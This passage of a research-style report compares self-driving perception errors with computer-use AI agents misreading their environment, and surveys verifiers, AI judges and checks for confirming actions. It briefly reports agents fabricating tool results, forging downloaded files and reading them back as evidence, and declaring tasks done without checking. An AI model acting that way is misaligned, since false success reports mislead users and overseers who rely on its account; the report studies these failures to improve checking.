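| **False detection:** a shadow registers as an obstacle | **Phantom target:** the agent looks for a command under a tab that doesn't contain it | Partial, because the shadow at least appeared in the camera image, while the command may come entirely from what the model learned about other programs. |
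| **Wrong class:** a woman pushing a bicycle registers as a vehicle | **Mistaken control:** an advertisement passes for part of a form | Close, because each system found something real and then expected the wrong behaviour from it. |
| **Lost track:** a pedestrian beside the car drops out of the tracker | **Forgotten progress:** a shortened history omits the agent's own edits | Close in effect, but the agent can reopen the files and the car can't recover the lost seconds. |
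| **Sensor delay:** a braking car's position reaches the planner late | **Stale screenshot:** a menu moves while the model is choosing where to click | The same error on different timescales, usually a fraction of a second for a car and several seconds for an agent. |
| **Unnoticed glare:** dazzled cameras report an empty road | **Unnoticed truncation:** half a table passes for the whole | Close, because a weakened source looks like a healthy one, though a row count can expose the missing rows and a road has no such count. |
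| **Misjudged collision:** a run-over registers as a side impact | **Assumed success:** the agent moves on after a save that failed | Loose, because Cruise's software examined evidence about the impact and misread it, while the agent often examined none. |

Driving systems also misjudge positions, much as an agent's click can land just beside its target, but cars tolerate these errors better. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) tested Baidu's open-source driving system Apollo in a simulator, bypassing its sensors and feeding it the true positions of nearby objects with chosen errors added. When a pedestrian stepped into the road, random errors of up to 12% in distance and 1.5 degrees in direction made little difference to how much room the car left. A driving system keeps a margin around a person that absorbs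 small errors, whereas a click one pixel outside a button does nothing.

### Continuous and on-demand observation

A car's sensors keep recording while its software decides what to do, but most agents look only once per action. Xu measured an average gap of 6.5 seconds on OSWorld, during which a car camera running at ten frames a second would record 65 pictures. Su and colleagues reported gaps of about 4 to 15 seconds on Android phones.

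*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) separates an agent's ability to read a changing screen from its ability to act in time. It uses five small tasks, such as clicking a notification before it vanishes or typing a login code before it expires. Screenshots arrived on their normal schedule in both conditions, but in the first the correct response stayed valid until the agent acted, while in the second the opportunity could pass. One agent succeeded 96% of the time in the first condition and 29% in the second. It could evidently read the screens, so timing explains the difference.

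In another task, the agent had to click a moving balloon. When the click went to the balloon's position in the original screenshot, the agent failed every time at the higher speeds. When the harness updated that position just before releasing the click, the agent succeeded every time, although the model took just as long to respond. Driving systems routinely do something similar, since the tracker keeps updating an object's position while the planner works.

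More frequent observation can't prevent every timing error. Chen and Wang compare two runs of the notification task in which 400 milliseconds passed between the agent's last observation and its click. In one, the notification vanished after the agent had committed to the click but before the click arrived, so only faster delivery could have helped. In the other, the notification had already vanished when the agent committed to the click, and a fresher screenshot would have shown this. A car faces the same two problems. A newer camera frame can change a plan the car hasn't yet committed to, but it can't correct a braking command that was sent too late.

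These tasks exaggerate the disadvantage of looking only once per action, because Chen and Wang designed each one around a change on the screen. Watching continuously brought no clear gain in task success when Su and colleagues tested it on OSWorld, where screens are mostly static. An agent renaming files in a folder that nothing else is changing loses little by looking once per action, but an agent trading shares could lose a lot by missing price changes.

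On-demand observation is also a design choice. People set the waits in OSWorld's official agent scripts by hand, from zero to ten seconds. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* describes a way to monitor the screen that takes less compute than calling the large model on every frame. A pixel comparison that takes less than a millisecond finds the frames that have changed, and a small image model processes each of those in about 7 milliseconds. Su and colleagues' watcher can also interrupt the main model while it is reasoning if a dialog appears. The watcher has to determine whether a page that has stopped moving has finished loading or only paused.

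### What repeated looks are worth

Continuous sampling sounds like an enormous advantage, but its value depends on why the errors happen. Suppose a detector misses a certain object in 10% of frames and receives ten frames a second. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance of missing the object for a full second is

$$0.1^{10} = 10^{-10}$$

or one in ten billion. If the misses are fully correlated, so that whatever hides the object in the first frame hides it in all ten, the chance is 10%. The detector has the same error rate per frame in both cases, and the risk differs by a factor of a billion.

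Even a little correlation between misses in different frames removes most of the benefit of having many frames. Suppose the detector always misses 1% of objects, perhaps because of an unusual shape, and misses the rest at random in about 9.1% of frames. Its overall miss rate is still 10%, but the chance of missing an object for a full second is now about 1%, nearly all of it from the objects the detector always misses.

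Whether driving perception errors are independent from one frame to the next depends on their cause. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) consider a car that misjudges an oncoming vehicle's position while waiting to turn left. If rain causes the errors, they treat each frame's error as independent. If the other vehicle's reflective surface causes them, the errors are linked, because the same surface appears in every frame. This distinction also affects checks that compare successive frames. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) reported that, in one simulated scenario, such checks caught more than 95% of brief position errors above 0.4 metres, but fewer as the errors lasted longer.

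In Piazzoni and colleagues' simulations, when the Apollo driving software followed another vehicle, detecting it in more frames improved safety only until it was detected in about 75% of them. The length of the gaps in detection mattered far more, and Apollo could avoid a collision even with poor detection if each gap was short. But brief tracking errors could still be dangerous. In a simulated version of the Tempe crash, the pedestrian was detected in every frame but sometimes treated as a new object. As the chance of this approached one half, Apollo could no longer estimate her speed and did not brake.

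An agent that takes one screenshot has only one frame, so if it misreads 10% of such screens, its risk is 10% whether or not its errors are correlated. Ten independent readings would all be wrong only once in ten billion times. Repeated readings of the same screenshot are far from independent, though, because they come from the same model and the same pixels, often with the agent's earlier mistake still in the context. Randomness in the model's output may sometimes change the answer, so the correlation needn't be perfect, but the risk that all ten readings are wrong is likely to stay much closer to 10% than to 10<sup>-10</sup>.

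A new screenshot helps if the agent's error had a temporary cause, such as a half-loaded page, which is comparable to rain obscuring a car's camera. If the model can't tell a greyed-out button from a working one, it will probably misread the next screenshot too. Yu and Carroll (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, describe agents that keep repeating the same tool call, even in legitimate tasks, and take this as a sign of a flawed picture of the state. These agents get another look at the environment with each call, but that doesn't correct their error.

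Average success rates hide this difference. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure it by running each task several times and averaging

$$(2p - 1)^2$$

over the tasks, where *p* is the share of runs of a task that succeed. Imagine two agents that both succeed 90% of the time. The first has a 10% chance of failing any task on any attempt, and scores 0.64. The second always fails the same tenth of tasks, and scores 1. If something detects each failure and the agents try again once, the first agent's failure rate falls to 1% and the second's stays at 10%. The second agent still deserves its higher score in one respect, since its user can learn which tasks to keep away from it.

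### Pausing and asking

A file seldom changes while an agent decides what to do with it, so the agent has time to list the folder and get the exact names and sizes. A self-driving car has to estimate where a pedestrian is from reflected light and radio waves, and at 40 mph it travels nearly 60 feet in every second it takes to check that estimate.

Stopping can itself be dangerous for a car. In Physics Today's *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer*, Cummings, an automation researcher and former NHTSA adviser, recalls a December power cut in San Francisco during which Waymo's cars stopped to wait for their remote operators and gridlocked the city. When an agent stops to check a spreadsheet, its user mostly loses some time and money.

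The agent's advantage has limits, though. Prices change and other people edit shared documents while it waits. The agent also cannot inspect some parts of its environment, which may have been the case for Gemini CLI and the new folder on the desktop. And an exact answer to the wrong query can still mislead, as when Anthropic's agent searched the logs for only one type of error.

Agents also fail to make queries that are available to them. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) analyses 900 runs by three models in ten scenarios. One recurring failure was to infer an answer when a tool for looking it up was available. A driving system can't skip its cameras in this way, because its sensors send data to the software whether or not the planner requests it. Assumed success therefore resembles any driving error only loosely, because the agent could often have got the information with one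 simple request but didn't.

### Observations that no sensor produced

A language model can write that a lookup returned $4,182.30 when it returned nothing. Does anything in a driving system come close to that?

A tracker often reports an object that the detector has just missed. *Failing to Learn* (2017) describes a system that finds a detector's mistakes by using detections in earlier frames to estimate where a missed object is now. A fixed rule derives this position from the earlier detections, so it is more like an inference than an invention, even though no current detection supports it.

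Driving errors caused by default assumptions resemble agent errors more closely. Uber's software, for example, assumed that an object newly labelled "other" was standing still. In March 2023, a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, also by Cummings, Cruise attributed the crash to a model that placed the rear of the bus where an ordinary bus would end, and rejected lidar data that correctly showed where it was. The most similar agent error is GPT-5's search for Word commands where its training led it to expect them, although the interface tree gave their actual positions.

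Even so, Cruise's software did not produce a false lidar reading. The true measurement was separate from the software's estimate, so engineers could compare the two afterwards. An agent's harness usually labels genuine tool results too, so an investigator can make the same comparison. But in later steps, the model reads its own claims and the tool results as one text. Some of Guo and colleagues' agents forged downloads and then read them back as evidence, so they got genuine tool results from false files. The driving systems in these crashes had no step that returned the software's own guess to it as sensor data.

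That difference may shrink as developers give vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, a role in driving. Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, asked six small open models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. When they replaced the road image with a blank one, the models still gave confident decisions. However, the prompt allowed only "yes" or "no", and the scores excluded any other answer, so a model had no accepted way to report that it could see nothing. The result is better evidence that these models can answer without using the image than that they would still do so if given another option.

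An earlier benchmark, *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), supports the same conclusion. It tested 12 models on images with 15 kinds of corruption. People did much worse on the corrupted images, while most models' scores hardly changed, which suggests that the models' answers had not depended much on the images to begin with. In both studies, the models answered questions and did not control a car.

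### Per frame, per mile and per task

Error rates for detectors, robotaxis and agents can't be ranked against each other, because they have different denominators and there is no fixed way to convert between them. For example, a detector might miss 10% of objects, a robotaxi might have a certain kind of collision once in 10 million miles, and an agent might fail 20% of its tasks.

Salay and colleagues set out what it takes to get from a detector's errors to crashes. For each dangerous situation, the chance of a crash caused by misperception is

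$$P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{misperception} \mid \text{situation}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{both})$$

Invented numbers for the left-turn example show that the share of frames a detector misses doesn't determine how often the car crashes. Say the car faces an oncoming vehicle at such a turn once every 20 miles. If the detector misses that vehicle for a full second, the car turns, and half of those turns end in a crash. With the detector that misses 10% of frames, the car crashes this way once in 400 billion miles if the misses are independent, but once in 400 miles if they are fully correlated.

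The error rate per frame also counts harmless errors. Salay and colleagues point out that missing a vehicle can be dangerous when it is close to the car but harmless when it is far away. They recommend counting only errors that could cause a hazard in a particular situation, which standard accuracy scores don't do.

Fatal crashes are also too rare to study with a test on a few thousand images. In Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, the transport engineer Steven Shladover calculates that American drivers have a fatal crash about once in 3.6 million hours of driving, and an injury crash about once in 61,000 hours. At ten frames a second, 3.6 million hours is about 130 billion frames.

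Tasks vary even more than miles do. One task may be a single search and another an afternoon of database work. Benchmark designers also pick tasks that are hard for their agents, while a robotaxi's mileage includes every empty street it drove down. An agent that fails 20% of the tasks on such a benchmark could fail much less often in ordinary use, or more often if the user's files and websites are messier than the benchmark's.

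*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide the rare catastrophic ones. They point out that aviation sets its target specifically for catastrophic failures, at one in a billion flight hours. The equivalent for an agent would be something like permanently lost files per thousand hours of use, but the public evidence on misperception contains no such figure.

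Salay and colleagues' formula could still help to build one. A developer would need to know how often an agent is in a position to destroy something, how often it is wrong about the state of its environment at that moment, and how often damage follows. Most laboratory studies of agents measure the second of these, in situations the researchers created.

### Published comparisons

Cummings makes the most direct case for a resemblance in a 2023 article for IEEE Spectrum. She argues that language models and the AI in cars both guess from patterns in past data and can't judge whether a guess is good enough. She lists failures that this would explain, including the bus crash and "phantom braking", in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints of phantom braking in two Tesla models.

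The argument fits the bus better than Tempe, where an explicit rule about discarding old positions contributed to the failure. Cummings also wrote that a language model may give you nonsense, whereas a self-driving car can kill you. That contrast holds less well now, because an agent with access to a company's live servers can do harm through its actions as well as its text.

Shladover, writing in Scientific American, sees "fundamental differences" between language models that put words into sentences and machines that drive on public roads. Driving software endangers people who never agreed to use it, so he wants it to meet far higher standards than desktop and phone apps, with explicit safety rules as well as machine learning. His argument is about how reliable a system has to be, while Cummings's is about how it goes wrong, so both can be right. His objection does count against treating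 a safety record that is good enough for office software as good enough for a car.

Other researchers borrow driving's methods without claiming that the errors are alike. Rabanser and colleagues took four reliability properties from aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other safety-critical fields: consistent behaviour, tolerance of disturbances, awareness of likely failure, and limited harm. Across 15 models, they found reliability had improved much less than accuracy. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes that AI systems in general have an operational design domain, a driving term for a written description of the conditions a system is designed to handle. The desktop agent Clevrr-Computer has an undocumented limit of this kind, because it treats every screen as 1920×1080.

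In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, who once led Tesla's computer vision work, described the route from a demonstration to a dependable product as a "march of nines". He said that raising reliability from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as raising it from 99% to 99.9%. The gap between partial-credit and strict scores on OSWorld 2.0 fits this so far.

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison in the other direction, applying the language-model term "hallucination" to cars. The researchers ran more than 18,350 simulations of a car crossing a street with traffic while its perception system received false information. Delayed and shifted positions significantly increased the risk of a collision. The paper defines a hallucination as a perception with no external cause, but it also counts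 missed objects, blind regions and delays, where the cause was present and the system failed to register it properly. Only the phantom objects resemble an invented tool result. The findings on delay are good evidence that a late sensor is like a stale screenshot, but they provide little evidence about fabrication.

*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) connects the weaknesses of language-model agents to known human safety errors, and looks for remedies in the whole system around the agent as well as in the model. For the errors at the bottom of the table, human errors may be a closer match than driving perception errors. A clerk who files a form, sees "Saved" and goes home makes almost exactly the agent's mistake, as does a reviewer who signs off a report after reading half of it. For a misread button or a target that moved, driving is the more useful comparison,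 because its engineers have spent years measuring how long such errors last and what a moving system does in the meantime.

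## Which checks catch a misperceived state, and what do they cost?

An agent might have to claim $86 for a train ticket through a company's expenses form. It fills in the fields and clicks Submit, and the page displays "Thank you". The company's system may now contain the correct claim, two copies of it, a claim for the wrong amount, or no claim at all. Checks differ in which of these errors they catch and how much they cost.

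### Stating the postcondition

A postcondition is a statement of what must be true after an action. For the form, the postcondition could be "exactly one new claim exists, for $86, with the status 'submitted'". "I clicked Submit" is not a postcondition, because it would be true whatever the server did.

The wording of a requirement determines which errors the check can find. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks computer-use runs after they end, has a model turn each task into requirements of this kind. The prompt requires exact counts, so "take one video" means exactly one new video. In one run, an agent recorded three clips when asked for one. Two other checkers passed the run, but VeriCUA rejected it after reading the phone's media store. A duplicate expense claim is the same kind of error.

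A postcondition can also be too strict. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, which Microsoft built to check web tasks. The researchers found that models often added requirements the user had never stated, and so marked successful runs as failures. When a model wrote the requirements and scored the run in one step, it also tailored the requirements to what the agent had done. The fix was to write the requirements from the task alone, before looking at the run. The researchers informally estimate that better requirements accounted for roughly half of the verifier's gain in agreement with people.

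A check can distinguish more outcomes than success and failure. *EchoPath* (2026) compares the screen after each step with the expected outcome and returns "succeeded", "progressed", "pending" or "blocked". If an expenses page is still loading after the agent submits a claim, a yes-or-no check might report a failure, and the agent might submit the claim again.

### Comparing the screen before and after

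An unchanged screen suggests that a click missed, but the change that matters can be as small as a moved cursor on a large desktop screen. In *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent whose checker compared two screenshots after every action. The checker's mistakes caused 61 of the agent's 223 failures on OSWorld-Verified. It got the screen changes wrong in 43 of those 61 failures, and in the other 18 it identified the changes but drew the wrong conclusion.

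Their improved checker separates these two jobs. Ordinary code compares the pixels and draws numbered boxes around the regions that differ. A model then describes the change in each box and discards irrelevant ones, such as the clock in the taskbar. At this stage it is given the location of the agent's click but not the agent's goal. It receives the intended action only after describing the changes, and then judges whether the action worked. On the expenses form, it would report new red text above the date field before being told that the agent had meant to submit a claim.

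With this design, the checker's accuracy rose from 80.4% to 87.5%, and its mistakes caused 27 of 199 failures. Averaged over four models, task success rose by 5.9 percentage points on OSWorld-Verified and 5.0 points on a set of Windows tasks, while the tasks took 15.8% and 13.3% longer, respectively. When Ma and colleagues revealed the intended action during the first stage, success fell by 1.4 points. The drop is small, but it fits agents' tendency to see what they expect. Drawing the boxes without separating the two stages barely helped.

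This check catches a missed click or an error message on the form. It can't catch a false "Thank you", because the message is a real change in the right place. To catch that, the harness has to compare stored data, for example by counting the user's claims before and after the run. It has to make the first count before the agent starts, or it could mistake an old $86 claim for the new one. VeriCUA records the phone's application storage before each run for the same reason.

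### Reading the result through another channel

After the form shows "Thank you", the agent could open the list of claims in a new page, or a separate program could query the expenses database. VeriCUA makes such checks systematically and can inspect the recording of the run, the current screen, and stored files, settings and databases. The agent's own statement that it finished never counts as proof. A requirement passes if one reading of stored data confirms it, and fails only if two separate readings contradict it. Otherwise, VeriCUA gives no verdict.

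Sun and colleagues compared it with a judge that saw only the final screenshot, and with a script that a model had written to inspect the device. The reference verdicts came from the benchmarks' own graders:

| | AndroidWorld (phone) | OSWorld (desktop) | ScienceBoard (scientific software) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Failed runs accepted** | | | |
| Final screenshot | 15.4% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| Generated script | 16.9% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
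| VeriCUA | 7.7% | 13.9% | 5.4% |
| **Successful runs accepted** | | | |
| Final screenshot | 69.7% | 75.0% | 60.0% |
| Generated script | 84.8% | 78.1% | 72.5% |
| VeriCUA | 87.9% | 71.3% | 60.0% |
| **Runs VeriCUA decided** | 82% | 78% | 70% |

The scripts did badly on scientific software partly because they looked for data in the wrong places. VeriCUA explores the application before writing checks. Its 13.9% rate on OSWorld is probably too high, since the researchers estimate that the official grader mislabeled 18 of the 28 runs behind that figure. Correcting those labels would lower it to around 5%, though the other checkers' rates might fall too.

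On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA wrongly accepted three failed runs with full access and three when it could use only the screen. Its strict rules about evidence kept false acceptances low. Access to stored data raised the share of runs it could decide from 45% to 82%, because the checker could confirm successes that the screen left uncertain.

One pass takes about 100 seconds and uses 39,000 tokens, compared with 60 seconds and 16,000 tokens for the generated script. It also needs deep access to the machine, which a company may not want to grant. The researchers recommend it for evaluation and training rather than live use. A person might accept that delay to confirm a large payment, but not after every click.

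### Errors that an agent can act on

The expenses service could do some of the checking itself by replacing its bare "OK" with an error that names the date field, gives the required format and states that nothing was stored. Tests by Sethi and colleagues showed that a clear error label makes fabrication much less likely. When submitting a form, the agent also needs to know whether it can safely try again. After a timeout, the tool may be unable to determine the outcome, in which case it should return "unknown" rather than "failed".

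Many models recover badly even from a clear error. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, nearly all open-weight with up to 32 billion parameters. The harness intercepted each model's first tool call, returned a fault such as a timeout, a rate limit or a malformed response, and gave the model one more turn. Accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points on average. Bigger models were not consistently better. For example, Qwen3-32B lost 38 points, while Qwen3-8B lost 29.

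This drop doesn't measure misperception, because a model scored zero even when it correctly reported that the tool seemed to have failed and suggested trying later. One of the faults was a refused login, where telling the user might well be the best response.

The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with an existing reinforcement-learning method, but corrupted the training examples with typos, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions. Although the training included no runtime errors, such errors lowered this model's accuracy by 23.1 points, compared with 31.5 points for the same model trained on clean examples. Without faults, the two versions were about equally accurate.

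The trained model mainly gave up less often. Failures with no second call fell from 380 to about 240, while failures with a wrong second call rose from 428 to about 460. A wrong retry is harmless for a weather lookup, but on the expenses form it could file a second claim with a different amount, so retrying is safer if the service can recognise and ignore a repeated request. The experiment covered only single requests and one small model, so it doesn't show how the method would work on a long task or with a leading model.

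### Interface structure, text and pixels together

TACTILE, the tool layer for desktop agents by Liu and colleagues, combines several of these checks. It first reads the accessibility tree, then adds text recognised from the screen where the tree has gaps, and falls back on the screenshot for things like drawing canvases. The agent receives a ranked list of possible targets, each marked with the source of its evidence. For the expenses form, the list might contain an enabled Submit button from the tree, with the word "Submit" recognised in the same place.

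TACTILE then presses the button through the operating system's accessibility functions where it can, so it doesn't have to aim at coordinates. Afterwards it checks the interface again for a changed value, a closed dialog or a new list item. If the evidence is weak, it records that instead of treating the step as confirmed. It splits risky actions into finding the control, drafting the content, verifying the draft and submitting it.

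With TACTILE, Codex completed 50.0% of a set of Mac tasks within 100 steps, up from 41.1%. Its completion rate rose from 45.2% to 55.3% in applications that exposed good accessibility data, and from 27.8% to 33.3% in those that didn't. A second test with four agents showed gains of 2 to 11 points, but these are upper limits because Liu and colleagues took the best result from three settings for each task. One of those settings was the agent without TACTILE, so the score could never fall below the baseline. Neither test separates the effect of looking again from the effect of better targets.

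The extra observation can be quick. In a recorded Zoom session, reading the tree took between 0.24 and 0.85 seconds, even with more than 400 elements on the screen. But some applications give no feedback after an action, as Liu and colleagues note, so the agent can't tell whether the action succeeded, failed or is still in progress.

### Commands instead of screens

If the expenses system accepts commands, the agent can skip the form. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, with the same goals, starting states and final checks for both. One group of agents could use only the screen, mouse and keyboard. The other had to use a library of application commands and could not edit the result files directly.

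| | Tasks passed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Best screen agent (GPT-5.4) | 59.1% | 456 seconds |
| Best command agent (Codex with GPT-5.5) | 48.2% | 188 seconds |
| Same command agent, repaired commands | 69.3% | 163 seconds |

The original commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the points the graders checked. The researchers used Codex to add what was missing, guided by the graders' requirements. The 69.3% is therefore an estimate of what complete commands would allow, and an ordinary developer wouldn't have those requirements to work from.

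An agent that uses commands can't misread a button, but it may not see other parts of the state. In the failures that Zhou and colleagues examined, command agents guessed default names and rules that a person would have seen in the interface. Some commands also behaved differently from their documentation. Screen agents often finished a plausible series of clicks and declared success without checking that the file had been saved. The researchers didn't count these failures separately, so there is no rate for them.

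More detailed instructions were a poor substitute for checking. When Zhou and colleagues spelled out the menus, dialogs and save steps for 176 of the tasks, the screen agent worked 21% faster, but its pass rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%.

### Does a judge share the agent's blind spots?

A second model can also judge the run from its record. It could spot evidence the agent overlooked, such as a red error message, but it can't detect a failure that the record doesn't show. If the page shows "Thank you" but the server stored nothing, even a model that reads the screenshot perfectly would accept the run.

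Models that judge an agent's run often miss its misperceptions too. For the OSReward benchmark, Sun and colleagues tested 27 models as judges of 1,019 runs that people had labelled. Each judge received the last five screenshots and the agent's written thoughts and actions. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. On 284 hard cases it scored 69.7%, about what a judge would score by rejecting every run. Every model's most common mistake was to accept an unfinished task. On the hard cases, the judges were worst at catching failures of perception.

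The judges seem to have relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. Removing the agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing the choice of screenshots altered 5% to 7%, no more than rerunning the same judge with some randomness. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) had earlier reported that 61% to 65% of the runs a GPT-4o mini judge accepted had really succeeded, whether the judge saw the screenshot, the accessibility tree, both or neither. These judges picked up the agent's mistaken belief largely from reading its account.

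That suggests giving the judge more evidence and less of the agent's own account. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, gives its judge the agent's output and a log of the changes it made, but not the record of its steps. This judge wrongly passed 1.3% of requirements and wrongly failed 1.9%, though the tasks differ from OSReward's, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. *EVIDENT* (2026) keeps the screenshots but extracts the relevant facts from them before judging. With this step, the judge's verdicts matched people's 89% to 97% of the time, compared with 58% to 72% from the raw images. Extraction can also lose evidence. In one case, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the extracted list left out the relevant visual details.

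The Universal Verifier also works from screenshots, and its results show that a judge can do so without repeating the agent's misreading. It picks the most relevant screenshots for each requirement and scores the run twice, with and without them, to expose claims that the images contradict. On two sets of web runs, it accepted 1% and 8% of failures, while WebVoyager's older judge accepted 45% and 60%. But the Universal Verifier also rejected about a third of the successful runs. Giving WebVoyager's judge the same underlying model cut its false acceptances on the first set from 45% to 10% but raised its false rejections from 24% to 44%.

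These low error rates may miss some mistakes because the people who labelled the runs for the Universal Verifier and OSReward also worked from the recordings. If a website showed a false confirmation, the annotators and the judge could both accept it, and the study would count the judge as correct. The rates therefore capture misread screens much better than facts missing from the recordings. VeriCUA's tests are more informative here because their graders inspected the resulting files and data. The agent and all the checkers ran on the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. A stronger model raised the screenshot judge's accuracy on AndroidWorld by only 1.3 points, to 79.7%, while VeriCUA reached 90.5% with the original model. A different source of evidence, with strict rules for using it, improved accuracy far more than a stronger model did.

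Adding more judges doesn't help much either. In OSReward, a vote among the top three judges was about one point better than the best single judge, because they tended to fail on the same runs. On 99% of the runs, at least one of the 27 judges was right, but voting couldn't identify which one. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) found a similar problem when models had to locate the step where a run went wrong. Two GPT-6 judges agreed with each other far more often than with two older OpenAI models, so agreement within a model family overstated how reliable the answers were.

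Asking a judge after every step can produce more false passes than asking it to judge the whole run. In *iOSWorld* (2026), one judge passed a requirement if any single screenshot supported it. That judge wrongly passed 188 requirements, compared with 79 for a judge of the whole run. A correctly filled expenses form would satisfy the first judge even if the agent later closed the page without submitting it.

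Some judges perform very well on their own benchmark. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), three people reviewed 480 runs that the judge had accepted and found 475 complete successes, five partial successes and no failures. However, 5.2% of the rejected runs in a second sample were also complete successes. A judge's error rate seems to depend heavily on the tasks and the evidence, so a developer has to measure it for each use.

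### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making if the loss it prevents is greater than its own cost plus the cost of its false alarms:

$$p \, d \, L > c + (1 - p) \, f \, A$$

Here *p* is the chance that the action failed without the agent noticing, *d* is the share of these failures the check catches, and *L* is the loss prevented by catching one. *c* is the cost of running the check, *f* is the share of successes it wrongly flags, and *A* is the cost of each false alarm.

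Suppose there is a 3.6% chance that the claim failed despite the "Thank you", as in the earlier re-reading example. Suppose also, using invented prices, that an unnoticed failure costs the user $50, any check costs 10 cents, and a person spends $5 worth of time on each false alarm. Re-reading the claims list, if it catches 98% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of successes, prevents an average loss of $1.76 per claim and costs about 15 cents. A judge that catches 92% of failures and wrongly flags 31% of successes, like the Universal Verifier on one of its datasets, prevents $1.66 and costs $1.59, almost all of it from false alarms.

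The price of running a judge matters little for one expense claim but more for training an agent, which can require millions of verdicts. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100 to judge the 1,019 OSReward runs, or 10 cents each, and GPT-5.5 cost $45. No judge that cost under $3 for the full set scored above 57% on the hard cases.

False alarms can also damage the task. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, an agent was making the 2 in "H2O" a subscript. The original checker missed the small change in the cursor and repeatedly reported that the action had failed. An agent that trusts a false report of failure on the expenses form will file the claim again. Re-reading the claims list carries the same risk when the list is slow to update.

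When alarms are often wrong, designers are tempted to suppress them, as Uber did with its one-second braking delay. Designers can also require more evidence before a checker reports a failure, but the checker will then leave more runs undecided. VeriCUA already leaves 18% to 30% of runs undecided, and someone has to review those or accept the risk.

Checking afterwards is also of limited use if the action can't be undone. The company can delete a duplicate claim, but nobody can unsend an email, and a bank may not return a payment. For actions like these, it's more useful to check before the final click, when the agent can compare the amount and recipient on the review page with the user's request. The payment could still fail silently, so the agent may need to check again afterwards. If the service offers no way to look up the payment, the agent can only report that it submitted the payment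 and doesn't know the result.
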